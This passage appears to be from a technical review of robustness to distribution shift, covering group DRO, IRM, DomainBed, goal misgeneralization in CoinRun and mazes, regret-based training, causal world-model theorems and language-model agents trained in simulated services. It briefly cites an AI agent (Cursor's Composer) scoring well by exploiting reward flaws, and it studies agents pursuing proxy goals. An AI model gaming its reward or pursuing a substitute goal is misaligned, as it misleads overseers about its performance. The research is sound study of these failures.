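Designers have to know or estimate each group's proportion in deployment, and they need training examples from every group that occurs there. Large weights also make the estimates less reliable. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 examples with these weights give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

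**Group distributionally robust optimization** (group DRO) doesn't require the proportions. It minimises the error of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_f\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model and $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. This also picks the second model, whose error on its worse group is 8% instead of 20%. No mixture of the two groups can have a higher average error than the worse group, so the 8% limit holds whatever the proportions are. If the proportions stay as they were in training, the second model's average error is 0.6 percentage points higher than the first's.

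Group DRO requires designers to know which groups matter and to have examples labelled by group. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that it can't protect a group that is absent from training, and that broad groups can hide failures within them. An average error of 8% for a group could mean 16% for half the group and none for the rest. An alternative is to guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data, as robust MDPs do with transition probabilities. But *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) points out that a distance large enough to include the relevant shifts may also include changes that could never happen.

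**Invariant risk minimization** (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same in every training setting. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns them into an answer:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every setting } e$$

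$R_e$ is the average error in setting $e$. The condition requires a single classifier to be the best possible one in all the settings.

Suppose a model has to distinguish cats from dogs. An animal's shape indicates the right answer 75% of the time in every setting. The background indicates it 90% of the time in one set of photographs and 80% in another, because most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. Ordinary training produces a model that relies heavily on the background. IRM produces one that ignores it, because an indoor photograph is 90% likely to show a cat in the first set and 80% likely in the second, and no single classifier can give both probabilities. If 90% of cats are outdoors and 90% of dogs are indoors in deployment, a model that relies on the background will be right only 10% of the time, while one that relies on shape will still be right 75% of the time.

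IRM needs no information about proportions in deployment, but the training settings must differ in the right way. If the background had been 90% reliable in both sets, nothing in the data would have led IRM to reject it. Designers must also assume that whatever was stable in training will stay stable afterwards. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that IRM's exact condition is difficult to enforce in practice.

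Reweighting and group DRO have little left to improve when a large network already fits every training example almost perfectly, because its weighted error and its worst group's training error are both close to zero. The network may still do badly on new patients from that group.

### DomainBed and WILDS

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight special methods under equal conditions. Its benchmark, DomainBed, consists of seven image datasets, each divided into domains. One dataset, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained on all the domains except one, then tested on the one left out. They tried 20 random choices of training settings, such as the learning rate, for each method and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training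 45,900 networks in total.

No special method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The table shows the overall result and the scores on one unusual dataset, Colored MNIST, where the relation between image and answer changes from one domain to another:

| Method | Average accuracy on all seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test domain |
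|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

CORAL, which had the highest average, makes the mean and covariance of the features match across domains. IRM did much better than ordinary training only on Colored MNIST, and only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test domain. So it can handle the kind of shift it was designed for, but in this test it needed information about deployment that designers usually don't have. The test didn't suit group DRO, because sketches are not a mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons.

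Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strong results of ordinary training to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, though they don't claim that special methods can't work. Augmentation itself broadens the data by adding altered copies of the training images, for example with different crops or colours. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, when it would be easier to collect a few labelled cartoons.

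*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects shifts that occur in real applications. In one task, models train on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 and then classify images from 2016 and 2017. According to *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), DomainBed and *WILDS* both showed that many special methods don't consistently beat ordinary training when researchers choose the settings fairly. The paper adds that ensembles, which combine several models, often do much better. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with shifting the field's attention to rigorous evaluation.

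### The case for broader data

Many image models now start from a network already trained on a huge collection of web images. CLIP, a common choice, learned to match images with captions by training on hundreds of millions of examples. It recognises drawings far better than earlier models did. This could be because it learned to generalise from photographs or because its training data contained many drawings.

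Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by controlling the training data:

1. They labelled 19,000 images from a web collection as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous.
2. They used these labels to train classifiers, which then extracted 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions from the collection.
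3. They trained one CLIP model on the photographs alone, and another on the same number of images after replacing 13 million photographs with renditions.
4. They tested both on photographs and renditions, after removing images of the wrong type from the test sets.

The model trained only on photographs identified 17.8% of the renditions correctly, compared with 40.8% for the other model. Their accuracy on photographs was almost the same, at 39.7% and 39.0%. The training method was identical, so the difference came from the data. Using more photographs didn't close the gap. With 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs scored about 40% as high on most rendition tests as models trained on an ordinary sample from the web.

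A special method can still affect how much of this knowledge survives further training. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, started from a CLIP model and trained it further on DomainBed's more realistic datasets. They then split the test images by how closely the original model had already matched them with the right label:

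| Further training | Images learned well in pretraining | Images learned poorly | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary, with test-domain data included | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Ordinary further training made the model worse, and CORAL didn't help. CLIPood, which keeps the weights and outputs close to those of the original model, did much better. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what pretraining already provides. That seems right for much of the gain, though CLIPood also beat the original model by nine points on the images the original had learned poorly. Examples from the test domain helped even more. On wildlife camera photographs, they raised accuracy to 92.4%, compared with 58.5% for CLIPood.

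More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that further training on ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, made CLIP worse on datasets very different from ImageNet. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of an image, describes a general shift from learning stable features to preserving what pretrained models have already learned.

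Special training methods often add little when the pretrained network is strong. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compared several of them with training only a final layer on top of the network, and found that their advantage often shrank to nearly zero or became negative, though it reports that its own method kept a clear lead. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method scored two to four points higher than the alternatives when the pretrained network stayed fixed. When the researchers retrained the whole network in one test, the method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training.

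A newer network design can improve the results of ordinary training without broader data. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists results for four DomainBed datasets in which replacing an older design with a newer one raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 59.8% to 61.9%. SAGM, a specialized training method, reached the same 61.9% with the older design. On the wildlife photographs, however, switching to the newer design lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 42.0%.

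### Where the method still matters

Broader pretraining doesn't correct a misleading pattern in the data that developers use afterwards. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight. If training starts from pretrained weights $w_{\text{init}}$, it ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

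The first term depends only on the new training data. The second is the part of the pretrained weights that concerns variation missing from those data. If the new data contain no night photographs, pretraining can still determine how the model responds to darkness. But if most of the cats in the new data are indoors, those data determine how much the model relies on the background, regardless of what it learned in pretraining.

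Their experiments with large networks fit this account. The researchers altered ImageNet in four ways and compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch that were equally accurate before the shift. Pretraining helped considerably when the test images were upside down or had an unfamiliar tint. It gave almost no benefit when class frequencies changed or when a tint that had indicated the correct class in training no longer did.

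On the satellite images from WILDS, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with a method that retrains the last layer on equal amounts of data from each group. Each improved accuracy in the worst region, and together they did better than either alone. The two corrected largely different mistakes, which suggests that they solve different problems.

Better data can sometimes replace a special method. In a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but 2% of the men are blond, so models use gender to predict hair colour. In one experiment, a pretrained model was trained on just 64 images: 32 photographs of women and a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. This made it more robust than training it on the whole collection. But making these images required knowing that only hair colour should matter, which is the same kind of knowledge that group DRO requires.

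Such data may be hard to get in medicine. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), ordinary further training of a pretrained network for biomedical images did significantly worse on every dataset than a special method that left the network's features unchanged. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) adds theoretical support by proving that the upper limits on error after a shift can be more favourable for robust methods than for ordinary training. However, these limits don't prove that a robust method will make fewer errors in a particular case.

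The evidence favours collecting relevant data first where possible. A special training method is most useful when designers know which groups or patterns could cause trouble but can't collect enough examples to balance them. Neither approach would help the house-price model if nothing in its data indicated how prices might fall.

### The indoor training effect

One would expect the deployment environment to supply the best training data for an agent that learns by trial and error. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found that this isn't always so. They built simple versions of the video games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, with 60 variations in total. In many of these, they added noise to the probability $p_{i,j}$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ after an action:

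$$p'_{i,j} = \frac{|S|\,p_{i,j} + \delta_{i,j}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{i,j}}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and each $\delta_{i,j}$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. The noise allows normally impossible events, such as a ghost jumping across the board.

Each comparison tested two kinds of agent in the noisy game, those trained in it and those trained in the noise-free version. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents of each kind. In several variations of all three games, the agents trained without noise did better, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The effect also appeared when the researchers changed how the ghosts or the opponent's paddle moved instead of adding random noise. MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*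 says the effect occurred "consistently", but the paper also describes cases where training in the noisy game was better.

Bono and colleagues tried to explain the results by comparing how the agents explored. When both kinds of agent had tried mostly the same actions in the same states, the one trained without noise tended to do as well or better. When they had explored different parts of the game, the one trained with noise tended to do better. The correlation was modest, at 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. (The paper reports both as positive, but by its definitions they should be negative.) In MIT News, Bono compares the agents to tennis players. A player may master a shot more easily indoors, without wind, but one who practises only the forehand there will struggle if the outdoor game also requires a backhand.

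The two-action example shows how this can happen. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 in deployment, and an agent gets only one training round, after which it always takes whichever action did better in that round. If it trains with $p = 1$, it always learns to take action 1, which earns 2.84 in deployment. If it trains with $p = 0.6$, it learns the wrong action 40% of the time and earns 2.46 on average. Noise-free training does better here because the best action is the same in both environments and is easier to discover without noise. With enough training rounds, the agent trained with $p = 0.6$ would learn it too. If $p$ were 0.4 in deployment, however, the agent trained with $p = 1$ would always take the wrong action.

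The effect is about how easily an agent learns from limited practice, and it doesn't mean that the best policy for a noise-free game is better in a noisy one. Bono and colleagues tested only games, mostly with simple algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. They did report similar results with a neural network on Pac-Man. OpenAI's robot hand did badly after training without variation, so a sensible compromise may be to add variation gradually, as OpenAI did for the Rubik's cube.

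## What an agent learns from a limited set of environments

Designers usually judge a trained agent by its score in environments like those it trained in. A high score shows that the agent's policy works there, but very different policies may work equally well. In the two-action example, suppose that $p$ is always 1 in training. One policy always takes action 1. Another starts with action 1 and switches if it ever leads to the bad state. Both take the same actions in training and earn 4.74, so testing at $p = 1$ can't show which one an agent has learned. If $p$ is 0 in deployment, the first policy earns nothing and the second earns 3.84.

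### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. A model that would work in deployment is among the top scorers, but it scores no better than the others, so arbitrary choices such as the network's random starting weights may decide which model training returns. In the case of the cats that mostly sit indoors, by contrast, a model gets the best training score only by relying on the background, so every copy has the same defect.

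D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. The model has two unknown numbers, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, and case counts determine only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$ fit a growth rate of 0.1 equally well. Under the standard equations, 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show that the forecast depends on the value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure happens to start.

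They then trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

A model's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones. Starting from a larger network pretrained on far more images raised average accuracy on pixelated images to 55.5%, but accuracy still varied much more between models on altered images than on ordinary ones.

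Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training, yet their performance varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

Training several copies is therefore an easy way to find behaviour that the training data don't determine. But it won't reveal a problem if all the copies learn the same wrong behaviour, as happened in a well-known experiment with a video game.

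### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character collects it or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

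In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated game levels, each with a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds.

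Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. The CoinRun agent scored badly even though its reward was correct. This differs from the case of Cursor's Composer, which scored well by exploiting flaws in its reward.

The success rate can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right will often bump into the coin. When *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have gained the extra 3.6 points just by avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

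Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a policy that cannot see the coin. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this policy would, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find it anywhere. The original 100,000 training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the end.

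The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to run right, since both goals fitted the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the agent's return. The critic's predictions were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

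The researchers found similar behaviour in mazes. One agent got a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was an error depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training reward was consistent with either.

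According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization can occur only if training is varied enough to teach general skills and a substitute goal correlates with the intended one during training. The agent is more likely to pursue the substitute if it is easier to learn or gives more frequent feedback.

Saying that an agent has a "goal" needs some justification. Langosco and colleagues compare the explanation that an agent pursues some reward with the explanation that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it sees. In a small grid world, the reward explanation had a probability of 99.99% for a policy that reliably walked to the wrong square, but only 7% for a policy that got lost. This calculation is impractical in larger environments, so there "goal" is mainly a convenient description of what the agent does.

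### Using regret to find the missing levels

Training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere can correct the agent, but designers may not know which levels they need. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding them with regret-based training, in which an adversary selects the levels with the highest regret.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and an agent that pursues the substitute goal gets 0.8 less than the best possible return on levels that separate it from the intended goal. If these levels make up 0.1% of training, the agent's average return is only 0.0008 below the best possible, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average may produce this agent. If every level in deployment separates the two goals, the agent will lose 0.8 on average. Its largest regret in training is also 0.8, so an adversary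 that selects levels with high regret would keep choosing the ones where the agent fails.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that separate the goals, and $\beta$ the share of deployment levels that do. On each of these levels, some policy that is perfect for the substitute goal loses more than $C$. If training guarantees only an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may produce a policy that pursues the substitute goal perfectly and loses more than $\beta C$ in deployment.

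Their second theorem shows that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment, whatever mixture of the levels it meets there. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally on every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any mixture of them. If the agent can't see the whole level, the bound must also include the regret it can't avoid.

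The guarantee assumes that training can reach the levels that separate the goals and that the reward is correct on them. The theorem about average return shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible, so the researchers ran experiments to see when it happens. They used three kinds of maze for a simulated mouse:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner.
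- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese is usually on a dish, and the reward is for the cheese, not the dish.
- **Keys and chests.** Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The share of training mazes that separated the goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With domain randomization, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish mazes. CoinRun agents needed no more than 2%, so no single share seems safe for every task.

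All the regret-based methods worked in the corner mazes when 1% of mazes separated the goals. The best was ACCEL, which edits levels with high regret, using exact regrets that the researchers calculated by solving each maze. This version worked in all three kinds of maze at every share above zero, even one maze in 100,000.

The methods failed when these mazes were so rare that the adversary hardly ever encountered one. Replaying levels can't help if none of the stored levels separates the goals. ACCEL could succeed even if the share of these mazes were zero, but only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. In CoinRun, developers would likewise have to let the adversary change the coin's position.

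ACCEL also did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret from the agent's best return so far. In test-like mazes with only 3 chests, the agent seldom got a high return by chance, so the estimate was too low and the adversary failed to select mazes it should have. The strongest results therefore depend on exact regrets, which designers can rarely calculate outside small mazes.

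If no training level separates the goals, the information needed to tell them apart may have to come from deployment. *CoinRun* describes an agent called ACE that kept learning in the test levels without receiving any reward there. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, ACE went back for the coin.

### Why coping with many shifts takes causal knowledge

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) argues that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to cope well with every relevant change in that environment. A causal model predicts what will happen when someone changes part of the environment, not just which things tend to occur together.

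Suppose a building's records show that floors are often slippery on days when a cleaner mops. Mopping may make the floors slippery, or cleaners may mop because spills have already made them slippery. A robot that only has to choose its speed on ordinary days can do so without distinguishing between these explanations. But if someone tells the robot that the cleaner will mop today regardless of the floor's condition, the right speed depends on which explanation is true.

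Richens and Everitt consider a large family of changes to an environment, each of which sets a variable to a fixed value or changes it by some rule. The family also includes all random mixtures of these changes. They prove that if an agent makes the best decision under every change in the family, then how the variables that affect the reward influence one another, and with what probabilities, can be worked out from its decisions. If the agent only has low regret under every change, its decisions give an approximate version of this causal model, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under these changes.

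The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices. Let $X$ be whether the cleaner mops and $Y$ whether the floor is slippery. With the same rewards for walking fast and slowly as before, a robot that sees neither variable should walk fast if the chance of a slippery floor is below 40%. Let $s$ be the chance that the floor is slippery when someone makes the cleaner mop. An observer can find $s$ without looking inside the robot:

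1. Tell the robot that the cleaner will mop regardless. Suppose it walks fast, which means that $s$ is below 0.4.
2. Tell it instead that this will happen with probability $q$, and that otherwise someone will make the floor slippery for certain. The chance of a slippery floor is now $qs + (1-q)$.
3. Lower $q$ from 1 until the robot switches to walking slowly. For an optimal robot, this happens when $qs + (1-q) = 0.4$, which gives $s = 1 - 0.6/q$. If it switches at $q = 0.75$, then $s = 0.2$.
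4. Repeat the test with someone keeping the cleaner away. If the robot now switches at $q = 0.67$, the chance of a slippery floor without mopping is about 0.1.

The robot's choices show that mopping raises the chance of a slippery floor from 10% to 20%. If it had switched at the same $q$ in both tests, its choices would have shown that mopping has no effect on that chance. In Richens and Everitt's version, the reward depends on both variables, so the same method also measures any effect of $Y$ on $X$.

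If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.3, it may switch when the chance of a slippery floor is anywhere between 37% and 43%, so the estimate of $s$ will lie between 0.16 and 0.24. If its regret can be as high as 1, the possible estimates with and without mopping overlap, so the robot's choices may not reveal the effect of mopping.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent receives an exact description of each change and has to respond without practising. Richens and Everitt point out that responding to a described change is easier than coping with an unannounced one, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge. But an agent that learns after deployment may get some of its causal knowledge then rather than in training.

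The agent must also cope with changes to every variable that affects the reward, including those it can't see. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to learn a less complete model. The CoinRun agent fails when a single object moves, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem requires that the best decision depend on the environment and that the observer know the reward function. It also excludes a few finely balanced cases in which a variable never affects the average reward. The most limiting condition is that the agent's decision must not affect anything in the environment that influences the reward. The theorem can therefore cover an agent that chooses a speed once or labels a photograph, but not a walking robot, which changes its position with every step. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents but don't prove it.

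### Recovering a model from an agent that pursues many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. They vary the goals that someone gives the agent and keep the environment the same. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy. Its choices then determine the probability $P$ of each transition with an error of at most

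$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.06 when $n = 101$ and 0.006 when $n = 10{,}001$. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy gives an error below 0.02 when $n = 10{,}001$. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If $P = 0.01$, the error bound at $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.015, which exceeds $P$ itself, so the agent could be quite wrong about how often it will fall.

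The proof again uses the agent's choices between two options. In the two-action example with $p = 0.8$, suppose the agent must take action 1 in each of 100 rounds. It can succeed by reaching the good state either more than $k$ times or at most $k$ times, and its first move commits it to one of these options. A good agent picks the first option when $k$ is well below 80 and the second when $k$ is well above 80. We can therefore estimate that $p$ is about 0.8 from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches.

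An agent that looks only one step ahead does not need to learn transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action taken in one state leads to another. Suppose its goal is to reach the good state on the next step, and it has two actions to choose from. It makes the same choice whether their probabilities of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, because it needs to know only which action is better. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough value for any transition probability from an optimal agent of this kind.

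One test of the recovery method used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

An agent needs to know less to pursue new goals than to cope with new environments. For example, an agent that knows how often mopping and slippery floors occur together after each of its actions can plan for any goal that involves them, even if it doesn't know whether one causes the other. It needs to know the causal relation only when the environment changes, such as when someone changes the cleaner's routine.

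### Model-free training and the agents it produces

Model-free training can still produce a policy from which someone could calculate the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents" and see this as a reason to build agents with explicit models. Their conclusion holds if "model-free" describes the finished agent, but it is a weaker argument against model-free training, because their theorem applies however the agent was trained, including with a model-free method such as PPO.

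In the theorem, an agent "contains" a model of its environment only in the sense that its choices carry enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues note that the agent need not use a model to plan. Similarly, if someone always takes the right side of a bet, an observer can infer the odds from their choices, even if they never calculated them.

Both theorems assume an agent that already does well across many changes or goals, and neither shows that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't tell which causal model is right if its training data fit several. For example, if all the data come from a building where cleaners decide for themselves when to mop, more records of the same kind may never show whether mopping makes floors slippery, but records from a building with a fixed mopping schedule could.

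An agent's knowledge of its environment also doesn't determine its goal. The 2025 theorem is about agents that pursue whatever goal someone gives them, while the CoinRun agent had to learn its goal from the reward. It could have learned exactly how jumps, enemies and lava work and still have run past the coin. Langosco and colleagues argue that such an agent may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, while a capable one pursuing the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

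## Language-model agents trained in simulated services

An agent built on a language model acts through tools, which are functions in other programs. To change a flight, for example, it writes the name of a tool and the values the tool needs, such as a booking number and a date. The airline's program runs the tool and returns text, which the model reads before its next call. Developers can rarely train such an agent on the live service, because training takes thousands of attempts and each could change somebody's booking. They train it on an imitation instead, so the agent, like a robot that learned to walk in a simulator, can fail where the imitation differs from the real thing.

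*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* argues that developers of these agents are treating an old problem as a new one, and that they should borrow methods from robotics such as domain randomization. This is good advice if developers can reproduce the ways real software malfunctions and training in simulated services improves performance outside them.

### Four kinds of mismatch in software

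The agent's observations are text: the user's request, the list of tools and the results of earlier calls. Training requests are usually tidy and in English, but real users make typing errors, and an agent may copy a misspelled word into a tool name and so call a tool that doesn't exist. Requests in other languages cause more trouble. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* cites an earlier study in which GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones. For Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, it rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the program accepted only English. All five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese. They have presumably seen far more Chinese, so poor knowledge of Chinese can't be the main cause of the errors.

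An agent acts by calling tools. In training there may be one tool for each job, while in deployment two suppliers may offer tools with the same name, or several tools may do nearly the same thing, so the agent has to work out which one to call. A robot's motors may lag, but the robot doesn't have to work out which motor moves which joint.

Transitions are mismatched when a call that succeeds in the simulation fails in the real service. A real service may time out, refuse calls that exceed a rate limit, return garbled data or stop accepting a value that it accepted last week. An agent trained only on successful calls has had no practice at recovering from these failures.

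The training reward often leaves out how much a tool costs to use and how long it takes, though users care about both. It may depend only on whether the agent completed the task.

### Services written as code

One way to make a training environment is to have a language model write the software. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5 to produce 1,000 imitation services with a method they call Agent World Model:

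1. GPT-5 invents a scenario, such as an online shop, and ten tasks that a user might want done there.
2. It designs a database for everything the tasks involve and fills it with made-up records.
3. It writes the tools as Python functions that read and change the database.
4. For each task, it writes a check that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt.
5. A program runs each piece of code. If the code fails, GPT-5 receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

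An average service has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. The database keeps the service consistent, so an order that the agent cancels stays cancelled. Wang and colleagues report a cost of $57.09 per 100 samples.

Most of the services still have bugs. Two language models reviewed 100 of them, and one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. They judged that the bugs made 14% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible, respectively. An impossible task penalises the agent for doing the right thing. Wang and colleagues therefore give the result of the database check to a language model, which also reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent or the environment was at fault. A completed task earns 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and any other outcome 0, while a malformed call ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

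They trained agents on 526 of the services with GRPO, a version of the policy gradient that is common for language models. The agent attempts each task 16 times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If four attempts earn a reward of 1 and twelve earn 0, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. These scores replace the reward in the policy gradient.

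Variety in training mattered here, as it does for robots. Training on only 10 services made the smallest agent much worse on unfamiliar tests, but training on 100 helped substantially, and training on 526 helped more.

The software around the agent can also cause a mismatch. To save computation, Wang and colleagues showed the agent only its three most recent turns during training. When they gave this agent its full history, a form of input it had not trained on, its success rate on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, fell from 22.6% to 9.4%.

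### Services played by a language model

Developers can also have a language model write the tools' responses instead of building the software. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Simia. OpenAI's o4-mini receives a description of the tools, one example of a past attempt and everything the agent has done so far. It makes up a plausible response to each call and, at the end, decides whether the agent completed the task.

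A language model can simulate almost any tool that someone can describe. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generated 73,883 tools in 100 fields, including options trading. Ordinary code first checks that each call has the required values in the right form. A language model then looks for less obvious mistakes, such as an end date before the start date, and writes the response. A second model reviews the responses, and the researchers discard tools that the simulator often gets wrong.

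To measure accuracy, Castellani and colleagues had the simulator imitate 20 tools that also existed as code. It matched the code in 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. If errors were independent, an eight-call task would be error-free only 61% of the time ($0.94^8$). The rate may be higher in real tasks, because some of the test calls were deliberately invalid and many of the mismatches involved only the order in which the tool checked for problems.

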